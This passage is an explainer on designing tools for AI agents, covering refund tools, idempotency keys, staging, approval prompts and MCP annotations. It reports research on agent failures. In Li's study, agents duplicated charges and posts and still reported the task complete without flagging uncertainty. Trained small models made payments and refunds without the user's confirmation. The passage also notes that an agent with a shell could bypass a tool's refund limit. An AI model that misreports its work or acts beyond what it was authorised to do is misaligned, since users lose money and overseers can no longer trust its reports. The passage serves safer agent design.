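- **Values from earlier results.** The agent may have to find one ID among dozens of fields that another tool returned.

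In one of the hardest tasks, the agent has to retrieve a database's performance between 03:00 and 09:00 Beijing time. It has to copy the database's ID from an earlier result and work out the names of three measurements from the symptoms. The tool takes times in UTC, so the correct window runs from 19:00 the previous day to 01:00. A time in the wrong zone has the same format as the correct one, so the schema accepts both.

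These results suggest that enforcing the existing schemas would help very little. GPT-5.4 got 58.7% of the calls wrong even with examples. If 2.1% of those wrong calls violated the schema, perfect enforcement would raise its score by at most 1.2 percentage points (0.021 × 58.7).

The share of harmful calls may be lower than these scores imply. Half of the benchmark's calls are from the two hardest of its five difficulty levels, and a call counts as wrong if it differs at all from the reference answer. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that 10 of 23 apparent errors were only formatting differences, such as "TechCorp Inc" instead of "TechCorp Inc."

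Models also still make formatting errors in some setups. When Yu and colleagues adapted the Berkeley benchmark so that models wrote their parameters as plain text, GPT-5.4 scored 5.7%, mostly because software couldn't read its calls. When given three examples, it scored 61.6%. Strict mode would probably have prevented many of the unreadable calls.

A schema can prevent more mistakes if its designer puts more of the rules into it. The rule about `NextHopId` usually appears only in a written description, but a schema could offer two alternative sets of fields, one of which requires `NextHopId`. SilentProbe found a similar benefit from moving a list of accepted departments out of a description and into the schema. However, a general schema can't specify what time a particular user meant.

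### Tools that turn a mistake into an error

Some designs make a mistake visible even though they can't prevent it. The coding agent in *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* edits a file by giving the file's name, the exact text to replace and the new text. The company chose this design because models that rewrite a long file often leave parts of it out. It also means that if the agent misremembers a line, the tool can't find the text to replace and the call fails, even though it fits the schema. With a tool that rewrites the whole file, the same mistake could delete the line without an error.

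Zup also wants the agent to read a file before editing it, but only the system prompt requires this, so the agent can skip the step. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) suggests having the edit tool check whether the file has changed since the agent last read it. A schema can't make this check because the result depends on what has happened to the file.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes how a small change to a parameter eliminated one kind of mistake. Anthropic was building an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and the agent's tools accepted relative file paths. The agent made mistakes after leaving the project's main folder, because a relative path such as `src/main.py` starts from the current folder and points to a different file, or to none, once the agent has moved. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, such as `/home/ana/shop/src/main.py`,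 which point to the same file from any folder, and reports that the model then used the tool "flawlessly".

Anthropic calls this kind of change poka-yoke, a Japanese term for mistake-proofing. A schema can enforce absolute paths with a pattern that requires a leading slash, but an agent can still give the absolute path of the wrong file. Neither company published error counts.

### Redesigning the refund tool

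The shop's `refund_payment` tool takes a payment ID and an amount, and its code passes the amount to Stripe as cents. The programmer could improve the tool in four steps.

The first is to rename `amount` as `amount_in_dollars` and have the code multiply by 100. The employee asks for refunds in dollars, so the agent can copy the figure. With `amount_in_cents`, the agent would still have to convert it. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* similarly recommends `user_id` over `user`, and OpenAI advises designers to move work from the model into code where they can.

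The second step is an upper limit, so the code refuses any refund over $200 and tells the agent that a person has to approve it. This works better now that the tool takes dollars. An agent that still uses cents will send 5000 for a $50 refund. That mistake multiplies the refund by 100, so the limit catches it whenever the intended refund is more than $2. With the original tool, the likely mistake divided the refund by 100, which no upper limit could have caught.

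Next, the programmer can restrict the payment ID to an enum. After the agent looks up the customer's payments, the harness offers only those IDs, and constrained decoding prevents the agent from mistyping an ID or refunding another customer. The programmer should include what each payment was for in the description, because Anthropic found that Claude makes fewer mistakes with meaningful names than with arbitrary codes.

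Changing the enum for each customer costs more because it loses Anthropic's discount for stored prompts. Anthropic stores the start of the prompt, including the tool definitions, between requests and then charges a tenth of the usual price for it. It is cheaper to keep the ID as ordinary text and have the code reject any ID that the latest lookup didn't return. If the employee has already opened the payment on screen, the harness can supply the ID itself. OpenAI recommends this for refunds, with a `submit_refund()` tool that has no parameters.

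The last step is a separate tool for full refunds, which takes a payment as input but no amount, so the agent can't enter a wrong amount. However, the agent could still call this tool when the employee wanted to refund only $50, and the customer would get the full $120. The $200 limit should apply here too, although it wouldn't catch that mistake.

After these changes, the tool for partial refunds could look like this:

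```json
{
  "name": "refund_part_of_payment",
  "description": "Refunds part of a payment, up to $200. To refund all of it, use refund_payment_in_full.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payment_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["pay_8841", "pay_9067"],
        "description": "pay_8841: two lamps, $120. pay_9067: desk, $310."
      },
      "amount_in_dollars": {
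        "type": "number",
        "description": "The amount to refund, in US dollars"
      }
    },
    "required": ["payment_id", "amount_in_dollars"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The table shows what each step does to particular mistakes, assuming that the harness uses constrained decoding.

| Step | Mistake | Kind of call before | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in the name | Refunds 50 cents instead of $50 | Valid but wrong | Less likely |
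| Upper limit | Refunds $5,000 instead of $50 on a large payment | Valid but wrong | The code rejects it |
| Payment from a list | Mistypes the payment's ID | Usually failed | Impossible |
| Payment from a list | Refunds another customer's payment | Valid but wrong | Impossible |
| Tool for full refunds | Gets the amount of a full refund wrong | Valid but wrong | Impossible with the new tool |

The agent can still refund the desk instead of the lamps, or $60 instead of $50. It can also send the same refund twice, unless the tool uses an idempotency key. Nobody has tested this redesign on agents, so the number of wrong refunds it would prevent is unknown.

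### The case for fewer, broader tools

The redesign turned one tool into two and may require a third to look up payments. A company that treated every operation this way could end up with hundreds of tools. Their descriptions would take up space in the model's context, and the model would have more chances to choose the wrong tool. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 tools, and Anthropic accepts at most 20 strict tools per request. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, Claude Code has about 20 tools, and its developers are reluctant to add more because each one gives the model another option to consider.

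Broad tools also work well. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only a shell and a text editor, solved 49% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in late 2024, the best result at the time. A shell lets the agent combine operations in ways no designer anticipated. If the narrow tools are awkward, an agent that also has a shell may use the shell instead.

But a shell gives the harness only a line of text, whether the agent is listing files or deleting a database. A dedicated tool gives it named values, which the harness can check or show to a person before deciding whether to block the call. Anthropic therefore recommends dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse, which are only a small share of the operations a company offers. The shop needs a dedicated tool for refunds, but probably not one for each way of searching its product list.

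Designers can also reduce the number of tools without making each tool vague. Anthropic suggests replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating events with one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. This resembles the advice to give programmers interfaces for whole tasks instead of building blocks. For larger sets of tools, both companies offer tool search, which lets the model find and load a tool's definition when it needs the tool.

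None of this helps if the agent can get around the narrow tool, as Zup's agent could through its shell. The shop's $200 limit is in the refund tool's code, so an agent with a shell and the shop's Stripe key could request a larger refund directly from Stripe.

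## How can a tool limit the harm of a mistaken or repeated call?

Even with the strictest schema, an agent will sometimes refund the wrong amount or refund the same payment twice. The tool's designer can still limit the harm. When the agent refunded fifty cents instead of $50, the mistake was easy to fix because the shop could send the other $49.50 once the customer complained. If the agent had sent $5,000, the shop would have had to ask the customer to return the excess.

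### A charge that arrives late

Suppose the customer orders another lamp for $60 and the shop's agent tries to charge her card. The payment service is overloaded, so the request waits in a queue.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent asks the service to charge $60. |
| 8 seconds | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout. |
| 10 seconds | The agent looks up the customer's charges and finds no new one. |
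| 12 seconds | The agent sends the request again, and the charge succeeds. |
| 90 seconds | The service reaches the first request and charges another $60. |

An agent that retries a payment after a timeout can charge the customer twice, even if it first checks whether the payment went through. The original request may have been lost, it may have succeeded without the response getting back, or it may still be waiting. Looking up the charges reveals a payment that succeeded, but it can't distinguish a lost request from a waiting one, because neither has produced a charge yet. If the agent retries while the first request is still waiting, both can go through.

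Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat an action in situations like this. The experiment had 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email, social media and software deployment. Li's software caused faults at chosen moments and kept a hidden record of every action that took effect. The instructions asked agents to carry out each action exactly once. Agents could look things up in most of the services, wait, or ask a simulated operator, who answered correctly after 15 simulated minutes.

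The nine models ran at their providers' default settings. Li counted six as frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash were weaker. GPT-4.1 completed only part of the main test, so it is excluded from the averages. The table shows how often the agents duplicated an action after each fault.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
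|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the response got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect, but the server reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight and took effect after 90 seconds | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked before trying again. This prevented duplicates when the action had already taken effect, but not when the request was still in flight. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post, got a timeout, looked for the post, didn't find it and published it again. The first post appeared at 90 seconds, after the agent had reported the task complete. GPT-6 Astra did best with requests in flight, duplicating 25% of them. On the same LinkedIn task, it asked the operator instead of guessing.

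Waiting longer didn't help the agents, because they didn't know how long to wait. All 123 that waited at least a minute before retrying created a duplicate. Nearly all used a service whose records lag behind events. If a Sent folder is two minutes behind, a search at 150 seconds shows the folder as it was at 30 seconds, so an email that went out at 90 seconds is still missing.

Double delivery happens because some networks resend a message when they don't receive confirmation that it arrived. The agent sees an ordinary success, so even the best model has no sign that the message was delivered twice. All eight models in the averages had almost the same rate.

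Frontier models duplicated actions less often when they had no tool for looking up past actions (13%) than when they had one (28% to 31%). Without a lookup they usually asked the operator, but with one they relied on an out-of-date answer. A real operator may be slower or less well informed than the one in Li's tests, but a tool's designer should at least tell agents how far behind a lookup can be. When Li removed this information from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of runs. Adding a warning that repeating the call would repeat the action made no real difference (24%).

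In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In 80%, it also listed nothing as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

These figures don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary work, because the services were simulated and Li caused the faults deliberately. They may also be too low for the same faults in practice, since the agents were told to perform each action exactly once and few users ask for that. Without that instruction, the duplication rate for requests in flight rose from 58% to 71%.

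### Why checking is not enough

Li also proved that checking alone can't solve the problem. Some actions, such as a charge, have an extra effect each time they run. A request for such an action might be lost and never run, or it might run later. Until it runs, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases, so the agent has no basis for acting differently.

If a request is lost, the agent can finish the job only by sending it again. An agent that always finishes the job must therefore resend any request that might have been lost. If the original was only delayed, both requests will run and the customer will pay twice.

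This happens only if the original request runs late enough. Suppose the agent always finishes within T of the timeout, and the service's records are behind by λ. A duplicate is then certain if the request runs more than T + λ after the timeout. For example, if the agent finishes within five minutes and the records are two minutes behind, any request that runs more than seven minutes after the timeout will cause a duplicate. Even a more intelligent agent can avoid this only by leaving the job unfinished or getting information that the tool doesn't provide.

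A service could provide that information by guaranteeing a maximum delay. The agent would wait for that delay plus λ, then check once. If the maximum delay is 90 seconds and records lag by two minutes (λ), the agent would wait three and a half minutes. According to Li, few services publish such a limit.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that the agent sends with a request. The service carries out the action only once for each key and answers any repeat with the original result. In the lamp example, the agent would send the same key both times, so at 90 seconds the service would return the earlier result instead of charging the card again. Stripe supports these keys, and rejects a repeated key if the amount or another detail has changed.

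Li's second proof shows that keys are enough. If the agent keeps sending the request with the same key until the service confirms it, the action happens at least once. It also happens at most once, because every copy has the same key, including any that were delayed or delivered twice. The agent never has to find out what happened to the first request. For a batch of actions, the service also has to continue where it stopped instead of starting again.

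In Li's original setup, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted keys. Li then let agents send a key with every action that would otherwise take effect again each time it was called, and added a sentence about keys to each tool's description. In tests with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, these changes cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents used a key in 98% of the runs with a fault, without being told to.

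The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again, for example by adding `-retry1`. A tool's designer can address both mistakes by making the key a required parameter and explaining when to reuse it:

```json
"idempotency_key": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Use a new key for each refund the user asks for. If you try a refund again, send the same key."
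}
```

Software can create the key instead, but it needs a way to tell a retry from a new request. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system that builds the key from some of the call's parameters and stores it for 24 hours by default. If the shop did this, a customer owed two $50 refunds on the same payment in one day might get only one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) includes the time, rounded to an interval, in the key. That allows a second refund later, but a retry just after the interval ends gets a new key and could cause a duplicate. Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and use it in place of any new key the model supplies on a retry.

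Li also compared keys with waiting, using the same four models. The waiting harness delayed a repeated request for a set time, allowed for the lag in the records, and then checked whether the action had taken effect. The table shows how often every action happened exactly once when the original request was in flight.

| Approach | All requests delayed 90 seconds | Delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours |
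|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 34% |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% |
| Offer keys | 91% | 92% |

Waiting works well if the delay is short and the harness allows enough time. With unpredictable delays, even the one-hour wait did worse than keys, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes, compared with about one minute with keys. The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose to simulate.

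### Retries by the harness

Many programs retry failed requests automatically, which is convenient for lookups but risky for charges, which may go through twice. When Li's harness retried automatically, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. If a response was lost, the harness repeated the action before the model could check whether it had already happened.

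The harness can check whether an action took effect before it allows a retry. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, at its least random setting. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

The improvement would look smaller against an ordinary agent, because the researchers told the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the version that could retry. The difference may be due to chance, but each retry could create another duplicate.

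In Li's tests, a similar program barely helped the frontier models, which already checked for themselves. A more elaborate program made GPT-6 Sol less careful. After being told that the program would verify any repeated request, the model asked the operator in 3% of runs with a request in flight, down from 12%. The program couldn't detect requests in flight either, so duplicates in those runs rose from 50% to 71%.

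### Changing only the interface

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls the agent's problem after a timeout "operational ambiguity". An interface is ambiguous in this sense if two different histories, h and h′, look the same to the agent but have no safe next action in common:

```
what the agent sees after h = what the agent sees after h′
safe actions after h ∩ safe actions after h′ = ∅
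```

When an agent can't tell whether a charge went through or the request got lost, no single action is right in both cases. The agent should stop if the charge went through and resend the request if it got lost. A designer can fix this by giving the agent a way to tell which happened, such as a reliable status lookup, or by making one action safe in both cases. For example, an idempotency key makes it safe to resend the request.

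Wang tested such interface changes with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison changed only the interface and kept the task, model and fault the same. When a response was lost after an action had taken effect, an interface with protection against repeats reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. The plausible range is wide, from 37.5 to 76.4 points, because the test had only 72 matched pairs of runs.

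Stronger safeguards also reduced "unsafe commits" by 50.0 points. These are changes an agent makes after the data has changed or the agent has lost permission. Suppose the shop's agent sees that a payment has $120 left to refund, and a colleague then refunds $50 for the broken lamp. If the agent also refunds $50, the customer gets the money twice, and Stripe accepts the second refund because $70 is still left. A tool can prevent this by numbering each version of the payment's record and requiring the agent to send the number it last saw. The colleague's refund changes the number, so the tool rejects the agent's call.

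Protection against duplicates helped GPT-5.6 Sol less than it helped DeepSeek or Qwen. Letting agents verify the final result reduced false reports of success or failure by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but not at all for GPT, which was already reporting cautiously. All three models recovered interrupted work in every run when the interface let them resume the earlier call, and in none when it didn't.

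Wang designed the tests to trigger exactly the failures that the stronger interfaces address, so the large effects are unsurprising. Most of the tests used simulated services. In a smaller test with a real database program, SQLite, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicates and three unsafe commits, while the stronger ones led to none.

### Preview before the call takes effect

A preview shows what a call would do before anything changes, so it can help when the first call is wrong, which keys can't. In the shop, a preview of the original refund could have read "Refund $0.50 of $120.00 to the customer". The agent had sent the number 50, so seeing $0.50 might have alerted it to the mistake. An employee would have been even more likely to notice.

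In Pan and Hou's example, an agent requests a maintenance ticket for the "downtown branch", and the tool returns the branch it found, the employee it would assign and a request for confirmation. The agent confirms, the tool creates the ticket, and a final lookup checks it. Only 25 of the system's 85 tools, mainly the riskier ones, offer such a preview.

On 50 tasks with the model MiniMax-M2.7, the redesigned tools raised the success rate from 64% to 88%. Besides providing previews, the new tools accepted descriptions in place of exact IDs and suggested next steps, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the previews. Average response time rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds.

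A preview can be out of date by the time the agent confirms it, but a version number can catch this too. A preview is also hard to produce for a shell command, since the effects depend on the programs the command runs.

### Staging and undo

Staging lets the command run but keeps its changes separate until somebody accepts them. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of damaged and leaked files, built YoloFS to stage file changes. The agent works as if on the real files, but YoloFS saves its changes elsewhere. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files it created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

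The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 11 small projects, they asked the agent to run a routine command that secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks without being told to look for it.

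In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes but thought they were part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. YoloFS had kept the original, so the user could still have restored it. But the study didn't test whether real users would notice such a change. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a suspicious deletion was easier to spot than it would be in a large project.

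YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation, Claude Code asked for permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. It completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 requests per task and completed every task, so staging isn't the only way to reduce interruptions.

With YoloFS, the agent judges its own changes until the user reviews them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use a second model to judge the changes. Their program, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports the command's effects to GPT-5.6 Luna, which compares them with the user's request. If the model rejects the effects, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

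Caper helps with commands such as `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary files but could delete the source code under some project settings. The researchers tested it with an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash, using 102 tasks in which an ordinary command would destroy a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the same command was harmless.

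### Asking a person

Many harnesses ask the user before a risky call. People who see the same question dozens of times a day may start approving without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may be fine, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver, and shouldn't be taken as a sign of growing trust.

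Asking for approval less often isn't enough to make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

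The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent acted. People in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The simulation had no real stakes and was too short to show how people behave after months of requests, but they approved unwanted actions long before fatigue could build up.

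A request should therefore help the person judge the consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the action is reversible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes linking the request to what the agent has already done. In the shop, for example, ten $150 refunds to one customer would each be under the $200 limit, and only a running total would show that the tenth would bring the customer's refunds to $1,500.

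The harness can also limit approval requests to actions that are hard to reverse. The prompt reproduced in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* lets the agent edit files and run tests freely, and tells it to ask before deleting files, sending messages or changing shared systems. An agent may not follow such an instruction, but Pan and Hou's system enforces approval in code. Each tool has a base risk level, which rises if a call affects more than ten items or can't be undone. If the risk is high, the call waits for a person's approval, and the agent can do other work while it waits.

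### Effects that nobody can undo

Undo works only on things the tool still controls. YoloFS can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo the disclosure if an agent has read a password and sent it to a website. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. Caper cuts off the network while it tests a command, because restoring the workspace wouldn't retrieve data the command had sent.

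Later actions can sometimes make up for a mistake without undoing it. The shop can refund a duplicate charge, but the customer may already have overdrawn her account. Li counted such a charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it. An agent can also delete a post or correct an email with a second one, but by then people may have read the original.

*Cordon* (2026) notes that checking an action before it runs can prevent damage but relies on less evidence, while checking afterward can examine what the action did but may come too late.

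A tool can delay a call's effect to allow more time for the later check. Railway's 48-hour window does this for deleted volumes, and an email tool could hold each message for five minutes. But Li's results suggest that an agent that looks for the message in the Sent folder and doesn't find it may send it again. The tool should report that the message is waiting, when it will go out and how to cancel it.

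Agents may not take extra care when an action is irreversible. After an ambiguous fault, the agents in Li's study repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but extra care should have made the rate lower for irreversible actions.

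## Do labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" make agents more careful?

A tool's maker can warn in the description, in their own words, that a deletion is permanent. A tool annotation gives some of the same information in a fixed form that a harness can check with a line of code. MCP has had four of these true-or-false labels since March 2025. Makers can omit any of them, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* lists the default values that software should then assume.

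| Label | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same parameters has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The second and third labels matter only if the tool isn't read-only. The hosting company could label its tool for deleting storage volumes like this:

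```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

The tool is idempotent because deleting a volume that is already gone changes nothing.

The labels' names end in "hint" because nobody checks that the labels are accurate. According to the definitions in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients should never base decisions about tools on labels from untrusted servers. While the labels were being designed, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it can't trust. The designers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give the labels, according to a blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026).

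Even an honest maker may be unsure which label to choose. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. A refund adds an entry to a payment's history and an email adds a message to a mailbox, so a maker could reasonably mark both tools as non-destructive, although the shop can't take back a refund or an email.

### Who reads the labels

The labels are mainly for the harness, which might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, or retry an idempotent one after a failure. The model may never receive the labels. When Kovalenko and Redchych trained their first small models to use tools, the models were given only each tool's name, description and parameters.

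Most harnesses don't act on the labels either. Yao and colleagues traced what 41 open-source harnesses (25 applications and 16 kits for building agents) do by default when an agent calls an ordinary MCP tool. Seven ask the user first, and 32 have no approval step.

Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 harnesses, because they either asked for approval anyway or never asked. The exceptions were Codex CLI, which uses the labels to decide when to ask, and Qwen Code, which leaves that decision to a language model. The read-only label has slightly more influence, since VS Code normally asks but doesn't for tools labeled read-only.

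### What the labels leave out

In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). About half responded, listing 98,291 tools in total. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one label and 61.7% had all four.

These figures make labelling look more common than it is, because one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and put all four labels on every one. Among other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one label and 30.3% had all four. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* found labels even less often in a smaller sample, where 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none. There, 72 servers had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none, so whether a tool was labelled depended on who made it rather than how risky it was.

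Many of the labels also carry no information. Makers had set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of the tools in the larger survey, but mostly on tools they had also marked read-only, where it doesn't apply. Only 3.1% of the tools were marked as destructive.

An accurate label can still omit what an agent needs to know. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip €100 over budget. The agent then tries to cancel, but only the hotel is refundable. The two booking tools could have identical labels, because none of the four labels covers whether a booking can be cancelled.

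The researchers list eight ways in which successful calls can add up to a bad result, and what a tool would have to reveal or allow to prevent each one. The labels partly address only one of the eight, duplicate actions. `idempotentHint` can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but it can't supply an idempotency key. The labels also don't show whether an action can be undone, since a deletion that the customer can reverse for 48 hours and one that is final immediately would both count as destructive.

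### Four effects and a rule for each

Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which every tool has one of four effects. Each effect comes with a rule for the agent.

| Effect | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: calculates a result from its parameters | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read: looks something up | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
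| Write: makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a calendar event | First read what you are about to change |
| Destructive: does something that nobody can take back | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive here because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. Refunds also count as destructive because they move money. This removes the ambiguity in MCP's definition. Each tool also has a flag for whether it is safe to repeat and a list of what it reads and changes.

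With this information, a program can check a run without a person or another model to judge it. The program starts with a fresh copy of the simulated office and replays the agent's calls in order. A run is safe if it passes three tests:

- The user confirmed a proposal before each destructive call.
- The agent didn't repeat any write that has an extra effect each time.
- The agent read the relevant data before each write.

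If the user asks the agent to cancel a budget meeting, the agent should find the meeting, propose cancelling it, and delete it only after the user agrees. If it deletes the meeting straight away, the run fails even if it chose the right meeting, because the replay shows a destructive call with no confirmed proposal before it. The run also fails if the agent doesn't finish the task or changes something unrelated.

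The simulated user agrees to every proposal it recognises, including proposals to act on the wrong item. The test therefore measures whether the agent asks, but not whether asking would have prevented a mistake.

### A habit tied to familiar tools

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model without a reasoning mode, on about 21,000 examples. Some were correct runs in the simulated office, and the rest came from public collections of tool calls. None used the shop's tools. The system prompt stated the rules, including the one about confirming irreversible actions, but the model didn't see the tools' effects.

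In a second version of the training, the researchers wrote each tool's effect into its description. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples so the model couldn't rely on the names alone. The table compares both versions with the untrained model. Unconfirmed actions are payments, cancellations and refunds that the agent made without the user's agreement across 547 shop tasks.

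| Training | Familiar office tasks completed | Harder office tasks completed | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed actions in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 52% | 74% | 7 |
| Standard | 99% | 82% | 83% | 24 |
| With effects shown and some tools renamed | 99% | 81% | 84% | 19 |

Standard training made the model much better at office work. On the harder tasks, which included unfamiliar kinds of request, violations of the three safety tests fell from 0.15 per task to 0.004. But in the shop, the trained model skipped confirmation more than three times as often as the untrained one, despite the rule in its system prompt. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to confirm based on the office tools' names instead of their effects. This fits the earlier result for AgentLM-7B, which nearly stopped working when researchers renamed `search` and `click`.

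Showing the effects reduced unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19, and the improvement in safety could be due to chance. In purchasing tasks, the share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but there were only 28 such tasks.

The labels may not have caused even this small gain, because the researchers renamed tools at the same time. They also didn't test the untrained model with the effects shown, so the experiment tests only whether labels can repair a habit that training had damaged, not whether they would make an ordinary model more careful.

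Other changes to the training had much larger effects. Adding examples of declining a request that none of the available tools could serve raised the number of unconfirmed actions in the shop to 64. Training the model on pairs of good and bad moves reduced the number to 5, but the model then completed only 67% of the shop tasks.

Standard training also increased unconfirmed actions in three other small models, from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B (with reasoning off), from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B. The untrained models completed at most 14% of the shop tasks and had few chances to do harm, so their low starting figures are not evidence of caution. The researchers didn't test these models with the effects shown.

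### Would a frontier model need the label?

All four of these models have at most 4 billion weights. Larger models may need labels less, because they can often work out what a tool does from its name. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rate the harm in 188 records of agents' actions, half of them harmless. The seven-level scale was based on whether an action was reversible, whether it affected other people and whether it gave someone new access. The records listed the tools and summarised their parameters but contained no labels for the tools' effects.

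The models' ratings matched a rule-based program's in 86% to 97% of cases, but all three models missed every case in which an agent's actions became more harmful from one step to the next. The harmful actions came from simulated attacks, but judging whether a deletion is reversible is much the same task when the deletion is accidental.

These models were told to rate harm and given a scale. An agent in the middle of a job has neither, and the coding agents had written flaws into their code that they were able to spot. So a label could serve as a reminder, even if it gave a frontier model no new information. It would add information mainly when the tool's name doesn't reveal its effect. For example, the name `volumeDelete` doesn't show whether the customer can undo the deletion, but MCP's four labels don't cover that either.

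### Labels for the model

Tool makers who want the model to know a tool's effect can state it in the description, which works in any harness. A short sentence there can also explain an effect that depends on the parameters. For example, no single label fits the tool with the optional `permanent` parameter, because some of its deletions can be undone and others can't, but the description can cover both cases.

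A wrong label could do harm, because models can follow even a false tool definition. An agent might well treat a deletion tool marked "read-only" as safe to try. EffectWorld's labels were all correct, so its results don't show how often that would happen.

### Labels that trigger a confirmation

A harness that asks the user before every destructive call doesn't depend on the model being careful. Yao and colleagues estimated how much this would help by pairing a sample of 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications. By default, nobody has to approve the call in 60.7% of the pairs. If every application asked unless the tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%.

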